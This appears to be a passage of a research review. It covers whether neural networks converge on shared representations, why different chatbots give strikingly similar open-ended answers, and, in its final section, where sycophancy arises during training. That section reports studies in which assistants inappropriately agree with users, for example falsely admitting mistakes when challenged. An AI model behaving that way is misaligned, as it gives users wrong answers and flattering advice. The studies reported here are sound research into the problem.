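One factor that can inflate similarity scores is width, the number of entries in a representation. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. If a network is wide and the test has few inputs, its table of similarities can therefore show each input as similar only to itself, and any two such tables are alike. Gröger and colleagues proved that, for random representations with a fixed number of inputs, the similarity score CKA approaches 1 as width grows, however weak the true relation. In the picture and caption test, the widths ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs.

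Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give a formula for the average CKA when inputs are paired at random:

chance CKA = √(D_A · D_B) / (n − 1)

D is a layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which its representations vary much. It equals (sum of K̄'s diagonal)² / ‖K̄‖². With 1,024 inputs, two layers that each have an effective dimension of 100 would score about 0.10 by chance, and two with 500 would score about 0.49. The neighbor overlap expected by chance doesn't depend on width.

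The second cause is the search for the best layer. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model should match which layer of a vision model, so Huh and colleagues compared every pair and kept the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 40-layer networks have 1,600, and with more pairs, the highest score is likely to be higher by chance. When Gröger and colleagues simulated networks made of noise, the best CKA score was higher with 128 layers than with 2. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so these errors can produce the trend that the hypothesis predicts.

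Their correction, called permutation calibration, measures luck directly:

1. Compute the score s as before, taking the highest value over all pairs of layers.
2. Pair the pictures with captions at random, using the same random pairing at every layer, and find the highest value again.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times and find the threshold τ that chance scores exceed only about 5% of the time.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

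A raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.44 if the threshold is 0.1, but only 0.17 if the threshold is 0.4.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and checked how strongly each measure still rose with the language model's capability. The table gives the correlations.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA, a version already corrected for width | 0.65 | −0.01 |
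| Procrustes distance, the mismatch left after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbor overlap (k = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The neighbor trend survived, but the trends in the global measures weakened or vanished. Gröger and colleagues also found that models agree on which inputs are neighbors but not on how far apart they are. They therefore proposed a narrower claim, that capable models converge on shared local neighborhoods, and called it the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis after Plato's student. Sufficiently large video models showed the same pattern.

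This is less damaging to the original hypothesis than it may sound, because a correlation of 0.45 is well above zero. All 204 pairs were also more alike than chance on both the global and local measures, so the dispute is about whether global similarity grows with capability.

### Whether the global trend disappears

Calibration may also overcorrect. Shi and colleagues point out that the chance level of CKA varies from layer to layer because the layers differ in effective dimension. Calibrating the maximum subtracts roughly the highest chance level anywhere in the network, even if the best match came from a layer with a much lower one. As models in a family get larger, that highest chance level can rise faster than the best score, so the calibrated score falls even though the raw score rises.

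Shi and colleagues tested this on four model families, measuring how consistently CKA rose with model size. Calibration reversed the trend for LLaMA-1, from 0.68 to −0.85, and removed most or all of it for BLOOMZ (0.89 to −0.02) and OpenLLaMA (0.88 to 0.18). In Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the chance level, the trend barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.89. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in all four families.

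For three of the families, they also forecast the thresholds from each model's own features before computing any scores for the new models. Combined with the raw scores, these forecasts yielded predictions of how calibration would rank the Pythia models in 352 of 357 comparisons, and all 352 were correct. So the mechanism seems to be real. The evidence for global convergence is weaker, because there were only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. Shi and colleagues conclude that the question is open.

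The layer search can't easily explain the result for unbiased CKA, either. This measure has a chance level of zero at every layer, so calibration should hardly affect its trend. Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed the trend by 0.06 or less, but Gröger and colleagues found that it lowered the trend from 0.65 to −0.01. Shi's group measured trends within each model family, while Gröger's measured them across all families together, which may account for some of the difference.

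Shi and colleagues also found that the neighbor-overlap trend, which had survived calibration, can reverse depending on whether extreme values are clipped, which is a problem for both sides. Transformer representations have a few entries with enormous values. Huh and colleagues clipped the largest entries before comparing models, which is defensible because they would otherwise dominate every distance. With clipping, the middle layers of BLOOMZ grew more similar to vision models with size, with trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbor overlap. Without it, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92.

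### How fine the agreement is

A beach picture's ten nearest neighbors might be any other beaches in a test set of 1,024 pictures, but in a set of a million they might all be beaches at sunset with a pier. Models must therefore make much finer distinctions to agree on the larger set. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the overlap between vision and language models collapses on larger test sets unless k, the number of neighbors compared, also grows. It concluded that the models share only coarse structure.

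Shi and colleagues measured the same effect on sets of 256 to 16,384 pictures and found coarse agreement that persisted as the sets grew. At k = 10, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. But the overlap expected by chance fell even faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the measured overlap rose from about twice chance to about 14 times chance.

Their results also show that some pairs of models are more alike than others. Each doubling of the test set cut the overlap between vision and language models by about a third, and the overlap between two vision models by about 14%. The overlap between Pythia models that differed only in their random seed fell by less than 1%. What pictures and text have in common can explain only the coarse part of the likeness between two language models. The finer part must come from something else the models share, such as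 their text, design or training recipe.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important distinction is between structure, meaning which inputs are related, and geometry, meaning how far apart they are. Neighbor overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so when their results differ, either difference could be the reason. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. It builds a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counts the links that two models' trees share. This overlap also rose with capability after calibration.

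They then required the lengths of the shared links to match as well, weighting each link by exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ), where d_A and d_B are its lengths in the two models. Here τ is a tolerance, unrelated to the calibration threshold. As the tolerance shrank, agreement weakened and the trend flattened for both trees and neighbors. A small τ makes the test very strict. At τ = 1, a link whose lengths differ by 10% keeps 91% of its weight, but at τ = 0.01, the setting called moderate, it keeps less than 0.01%. Few independently trained networks are likely to agree that closely.

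The evidence from spanning trees is also mostly local. Every such tree links each input to its nearest neighbor, and Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88% of those that vision and language models share. There were more of the other shared links than chance would produce, but they showed no established trend with size.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer a reason why neighbors would match across models better than distances do. In their explanation, a model represents each input as a sum of a few attributes, such as sand, water and daylight for a beach photo. Two good models may agree on which attributes an input has but weight them differently. Inputs that share many attributes will then be close together in both models, while the other distances depend on each model's weights and errors. As evidence,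 Bangachev and colleagues broke representations down into small sets of active features and found that these usually matched across models better than the original representations did.

They also dispute the explanation of width's effect. A wider network has room to represent attributes separately, so some of the extra similarity between wide networks may be genuine. Language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common English words than rare ones, and errors shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of a word's frequency. Estimates usually improve with more data in this way, and the pattern fits the earlier finding that models trained from different seeds converge most on frequent tokens. Because the corpus sets word frequencies, it also helps determine where models agree.

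Two papers from late 2026 return to the stronger claim. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) calls the hypothesis an unproven observation and proves a version of it under strict conditions. Two networks reach the same representation, up to a rotation, if their two kinds of data depict the same world and each network learns from pairs of observations that relate the same states of that world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that language and vision models already agree approximately up to a rotation when compared by their Jacobians, which are tables of derivatives. Because a rotation preserves every distance, this would be a kind of global agreement that the calibrated scores hardly support.

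### Untrained networks

All of these arguments assume that any remaining similarity comes from learning. Usama and Chang question this because the untrained networks in their tests had higher CKA scores than the trained ones (0.864 against 0.612). They infer that much of the similarity between language models comes from the transformer architecture, and that training makes models less alike. If they are right, the prediction task would account for little of the similarity.

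The CKA scores alone can't establish this. They are raw scores on 800 problems, from models whose representations have well over a thousand entries, so the chance level may be high. The chance level may also differ between the two groups, because training can change a layer's effective dimension. Gröger and colleagues fed the same random inputs to pairs of unrelated random networks and found that raw CKA rose with network width, while calibrated CKA stayed at zero.

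But Usama and Chang found the same order with neighbor overlap, which was 0.592 for untrained models and 0.435 for trained ones. They used each problem's five nearest neighbors among 800 problems, so the overlap expected by chance is only about 0.006. Width can't account for scores so far above chance, and the untrained networks do place many of the same problems near each other.

The random networks probably agree on which problems are similar because of wording. A random network scrambles its input but tends to keep similar inputs close together, so two problems that share a format and many words stay near each other in almost any such network. The 800 problems came from four test sets, each with its own style, which would make this agreement easy. A trained network can instead group problems by meaning or by the answer it is about to produce, and different networks may do that differently.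 If so, training replaces one kind of similarity with another, and the 0.864 is little help in estimating how much of the 0.612 comes from architecture.

The result also depends on the choice of layers. In the same paper, trained models score 0.944 with each other in the middle layers and 0.917 in deep ones, both higher than the untrained average. The 0.612 figure presumably includes layers that match far less well. A fairer test would compare trained and untrained networks layer by layer, with calibration, on problems in different formats.

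Usama and Chang are right that a raw score means little without an untrained baseline. Their stronger claim, that the similarity between trained models comes mostly from architecture, fits poorly with other evidence. The monolingual models scored high only when sentences were paired with their translations. Comparing vision models with language models is an even cleaner test, because a photograph shares no wording with its caption and an untrained network has no obvious way to match them. The above-chance agreement between vision and language models therefore almost certainly comes from learning.

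### What vision models can and can't explain about chatbots

This agreement is hard to attribute to shared alignment methods, because LLaMA and OpenLLaMA are base models and image classifiers aren't trained on preference judgments about replies. At least some of the similarity between networks must arise without supervised fine-tuning, RLHF or a common teacher model.

The structure of the world may not be the only other possible cause. People choose what to photograph as well as what to write about, and the categories that image classifiers learn are words. CLIP, a vision model trained to match pictures with captions, agreed with language models more than other vision models did, so exposure to language increases the agreement. Huh and colleagues do give one example that uses no labels or captions. They counted how often colors appeared near each other in small photographs and used the counts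 to arrange the colors in space. The result roughly matched both human color perception and the arrangement they recovered from language models.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object to inferring a shared picture of reality from similar representations. If poor light makes a horse trigger the same internal state as a dog, similarity scores can't determine whether that state means "dog" or "dog or badly lit horse". They argue that this requires finding out how the rest of the network uses the state. The scores are equally compatible with the weaker claim that networks trained on a lot of data develop similar useful structures, and the task explanation needs only that claim.

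These experiments do not support its behavioral side, however. They compare how networks arrange their representations of pictures and captions, and image classifiers have no habits such as flattery or repeated metaphors to compare. Even among language models, shared information may have little influence on what a model writes. Usama and Chang found directions in the models' representations that predicted whether a model would answer a problem correctly, and a predictor trained on one model worked slightly better than guessing on others. Removing those directions changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers, depending on the problems used. The test would miss information stored in a more complicated form, but its result is a reason not to infer that two assistants will behave alike because their representations match.

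## Different chatbots giving the same open-ended answers

A request such as "Write a metaphor about time" has many good answers, so when different chatbots give the same one, it can't be because the facts require it. Such requests therefore test whether the prediction task explains why models behave alike.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang and colleagues collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and chose 100 of them for their Artificial Hivemind study. They tested more than 70 models and reported on 25 in detail. Each model answered every request 50 times, with settings that allow a lot of random variation. To compare responses, they used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. They scored the similarity of two responses as the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 for identical texts.

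The average similarity between two models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. It was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 0.82 for DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our". Responses from a single model were also similar to each other. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

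In another test, Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 responses to each request and picked out the 50 most similar. These came from about eight models, whereas all 50 would have come from one if every model had its own way of answering. When the researchers plotted the time metaphors in two dimensions, they saw a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Developers keep training details private, so Jiang and colleagues could only suggest causes for the similarity, such as shared data pipelines or one model's output contaminating another's training data.

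### Comparing chatbots with people

The similarity scores are weaker evidence of sameness than they look. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the scores of responses to unrelated requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. For a stricter comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, took responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Responses from two models could therefore score 0.71 while expressing different ideas.

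Some of the effect remains, because 61% of the pairs in one of the original tests scored above 0.8, compared with between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas. But that test compared responses from the same model, so it is better evidence that models repeat themselves than that they resemble each other. The count of eight models is also hard to interpret. If the models were indistinguishable, 50 randomly chosen responses would come from about 22 models, so eight is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing.

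Schaeffer and colleagues also classified 2,150 of the original time metaphors, from 43 models, by what they compare time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of them, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. The second cluster, weaving, hardly exists, but the agreement on the river is even stronger than the original description suggests. Time was also an unusually favorable example, since it produced some of the least varied metaphors among the 12 topics they tried on newer models.

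People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, though. Jiang and colleagues didn't collect human answers, so their study can't show whether models use the comparison more often than people do.

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared answers from volunteers and 23 open-weight models to the same 390 open-ended requests in 13 languages. Each request had about three volunteer answers. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for answers from different people. Models were more alike than people in every language except Basque, where incoherent text from some small models may have lowered the scores. The models also wrote about four times as much as the volunteers. Davey and colleagues ruled out length as the reason that individual models repeat themselves, but they didn't run the same check on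 the similarity between different models.

One-word answers avoid the problems of length and embeddings. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name a tree, a tool, a fruit and so on. There were 96 prompts, and most models received each one eight times. Oak made up 95% of the trees named, while only 31% of people in a set of human norms named oak first. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human data, and the most common answer averaged 69% among models and 36% among people. The comparison is rough because the human data come from American undergraduates around 2004, who listed as many examples as they could. But a wider sample of people would probably have varied more, which would increase the gap.

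The frequency of words in text doesn't explain the models' choices either. If models had picked from the same set of answers in proportion to each word's frequency, the favorite would have had an average share of 12%, rather than 63%. Word frequency is a crude measure because it doesn't show how often writers give oak as their example of a tree. Still, these results make it unlikely that accurate prediction of human text alone produces such uniform answers.

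### Repetition within a model and likeness between models

Narrowing doesn't by itself make different models alike. Suppose model A gives answer *i* with probability pᵢ and model B gives it with probability qᵢ. Two answers from A match with probability Σpᵢ², while one answer from each model matches with probability Σpᵢqᵢ. The following invented example has only two possible answers, river and thief:

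| Case | A's answers | B's answers | A matches itself | A matches B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No favorite | 50% river, 50% thief | 50% river, 50% thief | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Same favorite | 90% river, 10% thief | 90% river, 10% thief | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Different favorites | 90% river, 10% thief | 10% river, 90% thief | 0.82 | 0.18 |

Both models repeat themselves equally often in the last two cases, but their answers are similar only when they have the same favorite answer. A theory of why chatbots agree therefore has to explain both why each chatbot gives so few different answers and why different chatbots favor the same ones.

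Real models are somewhere between these two cases. In the multilingual comparison, responses from the same model scored 0.857, well above the 0.750 for different models, so switching models adds some variety. To isolate the similarity between models, Parikh gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer. In 14 categories with full human data, the winning answer received 75% of the models' votes on average, compared with 34% of people's. Models that did not give the most popular answer also tended to agree on the second choice. For example, 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup were mustard. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian.

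The likeness is mostly in what models say, and much less in how they say it. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures of meaning, wording, grammar, structure and style. For each measure, they calculated

N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

where D is the average distance between two random responses, between responses from different models to the same request, or between responses from the same model. N is 1 if different models are as close as repeated answers from one model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random responses. For overall meaning, measured with embeddings, N was (0.895 − 0.176)/(0.895 − 0.101), or 0.905. It was only 0.341 for one measure of shared wording and 0.115 for the way responses open.

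The choice of measure also affects whether models seem to be growing more alike. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, used embeddings and found that output diversity fell over three years of releases. Qiu and colleagues also used embeddings and found that models from different families moved 10% closer between 2024 and 2026. But when they matched responses sentence by sentence, the distance grew by 9.6%. People's judgments of whether two responses mean the same thing correlated better with the sentence measure (0.606) than with embeddings (0.417). The trend was clearer within individual models, with newer ones repeating themselves more on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly.

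### Tracing similarity through post-training

The simplest way to find where narrowing begins is stage tracing, which means measuring a behavior at each checkpoint of a lineage. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, did this with the 100 Hivemind requests and four models. Two were OLMo 3 models, and two were Tülu 3 models, which start from Meta's Llama 3.1. The table gives the average similarity among 50 responses from the same model:

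| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that answers have already converged strongly after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. The requests that produced the most uniform answers after one training stage nearly always did so after the next. Later training therefore seems to strengthen an existing pattern.

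The numbers for OLMo 3 support this. The evidence from Tülu 3 is weaker, because its 8B model scored 0.706 after SFT. Schaeffer and colleagues found about the same score for responses with different ideas, using the same embedding model and half of the same requests. By that standard, most of the 8B model's convergence appeared during DPO.

DPO also brought the two families closer to each other. Qiu and colleagues found that the embedding distance between OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 responses fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR. The Allen Institute for AI created both post-training recipes, so some of this convergence may come from shared methods and data. However, the models came to differ more in their use of headers and in how they open and close a response.

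### Bringing out a model's favorite images

The scores after SFT can't show whether fine-tuning created the narrowing or revealed something already there. To find out, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They used 950 examples from LIMA, a small set of questions and answers with no requests for metaphors, and added 30 metaphors in the form "X is a Y". None of the added metaphors were about the five topics they planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images they expected to see.

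The fine-tuned model then wrote 100 metaphors on each of the five topics. For four topics, one image was clearly the most common, with time described as a river, nostalgia as a photograph, doubt as a shadow and language as a map. The metaphors for hope varied widely. On average, the most common image for a topic appeared in 39% of its metaphors. The fine-tuning data had taught the model a format, so the tendency to use these images probably came from pretraining.

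Parikh found the same thing without fine-tuning or sampling. He took about six popular answers in each category and checked which one a base model gave the highest probability. That answer was the overall favorite of the 105 models in 56% to 68% of categories, depending on the base model, compared with 17% expected by chance. In the OLMo 3.1 32B lineage, the figure was 68% both before and after SFT, but SFT raised the favorite's share of the probability among these answers from 0.44 to 0.58.

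These results suggest that many of the models' favorite answers more likely come from the prediction task or the shared corpus than from shared post-training. They are weaker evidence that human text in particular is the source, because Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 both appeared after chatbot writing had begun to fill the web.

### Planting new metaphors

Fortier and colleagues also tried to change which images the model used most. In separate training runs, they added a single metaphor for each topic, using either an image the model already used often or one it never produced. Then they asked for a metaphor, wording the request exactly as in the training example.

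| Image added once per topic | How often the model used it afterwards |
|---|---|
| The model's favorite | 48% to 92% |
| Its sixth most common image | 1% to 12% |
| A food it had never used | Never |

The food metaphors were odd but sensible. One compared time to a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon, and another compared doubt to sushi left out too long. After training on the sandwich metaphor, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. Repeating the experiment with full fine-tuning, which updates all of the model's parameters, gave the same result for the food metaphors.

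From this, they concluded that SFT can amplify a preference but can't introduce one. Their own follow-up contradicts the second half, because the model did learn the food metaphor for time when they repeated it five to seven times in the training data. An unfamiliar image only needed more examples than a familiar one.

The five to seven examples made up roughly 0.5% to 0.7% of this dataset, and the model went through the data 14 times. In a dataset of two million examples, the same share would be more than 10,000 examples. A single odd metaphor is unlikely to appear that often, but a developer who fine-tunes on another model's responses could easily include that many instances of a common habit, such as a stock opening phrase.

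### Three post-trained versions of one base model

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) gives the fine-tuning data a larger role. It studies three sets of models built from the same base, Olmo 3 7B. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, Instruct models answer directly, and RL-Zero models go straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

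Karouzos and colleagues took 16 responses to each prompt and measured the average distance between their embeddings. They covered 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and questions about contested values. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity:

| Version | Source of the SFT responses | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
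| Think | Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | Several sources, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | No SFT | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct at the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage to the data. Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by two related teacher models, which probably solve problems in similar ways. Instruct's 2.2 million examples came from a wider range of sources. The reasoning format is a less likely cause, because suppressing the written reasoning left Think's answers to open-ended requests almost as uniform as before.

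However, the developers started the Instruct version's SFT from the Think version, which had already been through SFT, rather than from the base model. Its figure of −38% therefore reflects two rounds of fine-tuning. The second round restored a median of 40% of the variety that the first had removed across tasks. This makes the datasets harder to compare, but it also shows that fine-tuning can widen a model's range of answers as well as narrow it. Any large new dataset might have had the same effect.

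The averages also combine very different results across tasks. On one set of news summaries, Think lost 80% of the base model's diversity at SFT and Instruct lost 37%. On stories, which are closer to metaphors, the losses were 56% and 49%. On WildBench, a collection of real user requests, Instruct lost more than Think, 61% compared with 52%. So the choice of teachers seems to matter much less for the kind of request in the Hivemind study than the headline figures suggest.

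RL-Zero's 93% suggests that rewarding checkable answers doesn't by itself cause the collapse, but the RL-Zero models kept much of the base model's variety partly by staying similar to it. An AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, while it preferred Think's and Instruct's more than 97% of the time. On grade-school mathematics, RL-Zero models solved 50% to 61% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. Some of the variety that post-training removes consists of wrong answers, which aren't worth keeping. On one coding test, less than a tenth of the lost diversity was among correct programs.

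### How far the two studies conflict

The two studies mostly agree on when answers become less varied. In both, answers are much more uniform after SFT than one would expect from a base model, and DPO makes them more uniform still unless little variety is left. Fortier and colleagues' OLMo 3 checkpoints appear to belong to the Instruct lineage. If so, they may have scored higher than Tülu after SFT because they had already trained on answers from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

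The two studies disagree about what the fine-tuning data contributes, but they measured different things. Fortier and colleagues mainly measured which metaphor a model uses most, while Karouzos and colleagues measured how widely its responses vary across tasks that include algebra and programming. A model can start using its most common metaphor much more often, so the variety of its responses could change while the most common metaphor stays the same. The studies also used different embedding models and sampling settings. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which favors likely words more than the 1.0 that Fortier and colleagues used.

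The choice of baseline matters more. Karouzos and colleagues measure every loss of diversity against the base model, but the base model's own diversity depends heavily on the prompt. Fortier and colleagues gave three base models the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" and got varied continuations, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of it, the answers became nearly as uniform as those of a post-trained assistant. Post-training therefore appears to remove a great deal of variety when measured from the first prompt, but much less when measured from the second.

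Other text had similar effects. After three well-known metaphors, 82% of the continuations compared time to a river. After three less conventional ones, only 27% did, and most of the remaining continuations were spread over 26 different images. This suggests that a base model has learned both clichéd and original ways of writing and uses the surrounding text to predict which will follow. Post-training then makes one the default.

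On this reading, the studies are largely compatible. Pretraining ranks the likely answers, and post-training determines how strongly the model favors the highest-ranked ones. Fine-tuning data can also introduce new favorites, as it did with the food metaphor. The Olmo 3 results don't show that the data determines which answers a model prefers, because Karouzos and colleagues measured only the variety of answers within each model. They didn't check whether Think, Instruct and models from other developers favored the same answers.

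### The same narrowing with different favorites

If prediction alone determined the favorites, base models from different developers should share them. Fortier and colleagues' prompted base models sometimes do. These are the most common images after the assistant-style opening:

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | shadow (51%) | shadow (30%) | shadow (37%) |
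| Language | bridge (21%) | bridge (56%) | bridge (43%) |
| Time | river (87%) | thief (85%) | thief (76%) |
| Hope | light (33%) | candle (29%) | lighthouse (34%) |
| Nostalgia | time machine (30%) | blanket (31%) | ghost (16%) |

For time, all three models narrow sharply, but not to the same image. For nostalgia, each model has a different most common image, while the three images of hope are closely related. Narrowing is therefore more common across the models than agreement on a particular image. The results for doubt and language fit the task explanation or the shared corpus well, because these are base models from three developers. The results for time and nostalgia suggest that several images can be likely enough to become a model's most common answer, and that smaller differences in training determine which one does.

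Post-training can also change which metaphor a model uses most often. The OLMo 3 7B base model most often compares time to a thief, but all six samples that Fortier and colleagues print from the post-trained OLMo 3 models compare it to a river. This is only weak evidence because there are so few samples and the prompts differed. In Llama 3.1, their small fine-tuning run changed the most common answers from a bridge to a map and from a time machine to a photograph. If base models start with different metaphors for time and the finished chatbots nearly all use a river, shared training practice may explain some of the agreement.

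### Distillation

Distillation is the most direct way for one developer's models to pass their habits to another's. Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's responses uses the same loss as pretraining, with the teacher's probabilities as the target. If the training works perfectly and includes enough examples, a teacher that outputs "river" 90% of the time will produce a student that does the same.

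With several teachers, the ideal student learns the average of their answers. If one teacher gives "river" 90% of the time and another gives "thief" 90% of the time, a student trained on equal numbers of examples from each will give the two answers equally often. Karouzos and colleagues therefore advise developers who want varied output not to rely on only one or two teachers. But if every teacher usually gives "river", adding more teachers won't help. In 28 of Parikh's 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of all answers across the 105 models, so even a broad selection of today's chatbots would often pass on the same most common answer.

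The Allen Institute trained its Olmo 3 models on responses from models by Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI, so this route exists. Jiang and colleagues also found that GPT and Qwen models tended to be unusually similar to models outside their own families. This could be because other developers often train on GPT and Qwen responses, or because those models give the most typical answers.

Parikh traced one possible case to the training data. When he asked the models to pick any word, they gave "serendipity" 46% of the time. The OLMo 3.1 32B base model never gave it in 199 attempts, but after SFT it was the model's most common answer, at 14%. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples, but some of those include a simulated random-word tool whose output was written by an AI model, and the tool returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. This link is only a correlation,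 and the share of "serendipity" answers fell to 2% by the end of post-training. The smaller OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models did not produce the word at any stage.

DeepSeek's models give reason to doubt that distillation is a sufficient explanation. The company distilled its reasoning model R1 into the chat model V3-0324, which gave the same answer eight times out of eight in 35 of the 96 categories. A later model, V3.2, descends from the same base and also has synthetic reasoning in its training history, but it was that consistent in only 7 categories and was among the most unusual models in the census. Other parts of training can evidently offset whatever narrowing distillation causes.

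None of these studies trains copies of one base model with teacher models that have different preferences to see which preferences each copy acquires. Such a test would isolate the effect between developers. The work with planted metaphors comes closest, because it shows that a few repetitions can teach a model a preference it lacked.

### AI-written web text

Developers can also copy one another's chatbots unintentionally. People publish chatbots' answers online, crawlers collect them, and developers train the next generation of base models on them. If base models favor the same answers for this reason, the similarity would look like evidence that the prediction task makes models alike, even though it came from earlier chatbots. Qwen3's base model needed less prompting than the others to answer uniformly, and Fortier and colleagues suspect this is because its pretraining data included more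 assistant-style text.

If AI-written text were a major cause, models should become more alike as it accumulates. Patel and colleagues found such a trend with embeddings, but differences in sentence-level content have grown. Parikh found no overall trend toward the common answer among six leading model lines once he separated small models from flagships. These mixed results don't rule out AI-written text as a major cause, because later changes in post-training could hide an effect on base models.

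The shared favorites may have different origins. People called time a river and a thief long before chatbots existed, so base models could have learned both metaphors from human writing. Models trained only on text from before 1931 saw no chatbot output in pretraining, so their habits are a better guide to what human text alone can produce. "Serendipity" is more likely to be a chatbot habit, yet the OLMo base model, trained on the recent web, never chose it. For that word at least, instruction data is a more plausible source than the web.

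## Sycophancy traced through the stages of training

Sycophancy can do more harm than a shared tendency to use river metaphors, because a model that tells users what they want to hear may give them wrong answers and bad advice. The metaphors do little harm.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophancy only when it is inappropriate, because users are often right. Agreement is inappropriate when a model endorses something it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. For example, a model may adopt the user's political opinion, praise a weak argument because the user wrote it, or drop a correct answer when the user objects. These behaviors may not have the same cause.

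### The early disagreement

In 2022, Perez and colleagues gave models a user's short biography and beliefs, followed by the user's question about which of two positions to support on politics, philosophy or language-processing research. Large pretrained models already tended to choose the user's side, and RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found the same tendency in Google's largest PaLM base models, and instruction tuning strengthened it. That year, however, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist ran the questions about language-processing research on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy at any size. Only some later, instruction-tuned models clearly sided with the user. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount this dispute and try to resolve it in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*.

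Either result is plausible for a base model, because people agree with the previous speaker more often on some websites than on others.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined the role of human preferences in sycophancy and tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer.

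The developers had trained all five assistants on human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a bias in such data. They took 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared, had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, and estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favored truthful responses.

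Training on these preferences had mixed effects. Two kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but two kinds decreased when the researchers instead picked the response that Claude 2's preference model scored highest. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) probably contributed.

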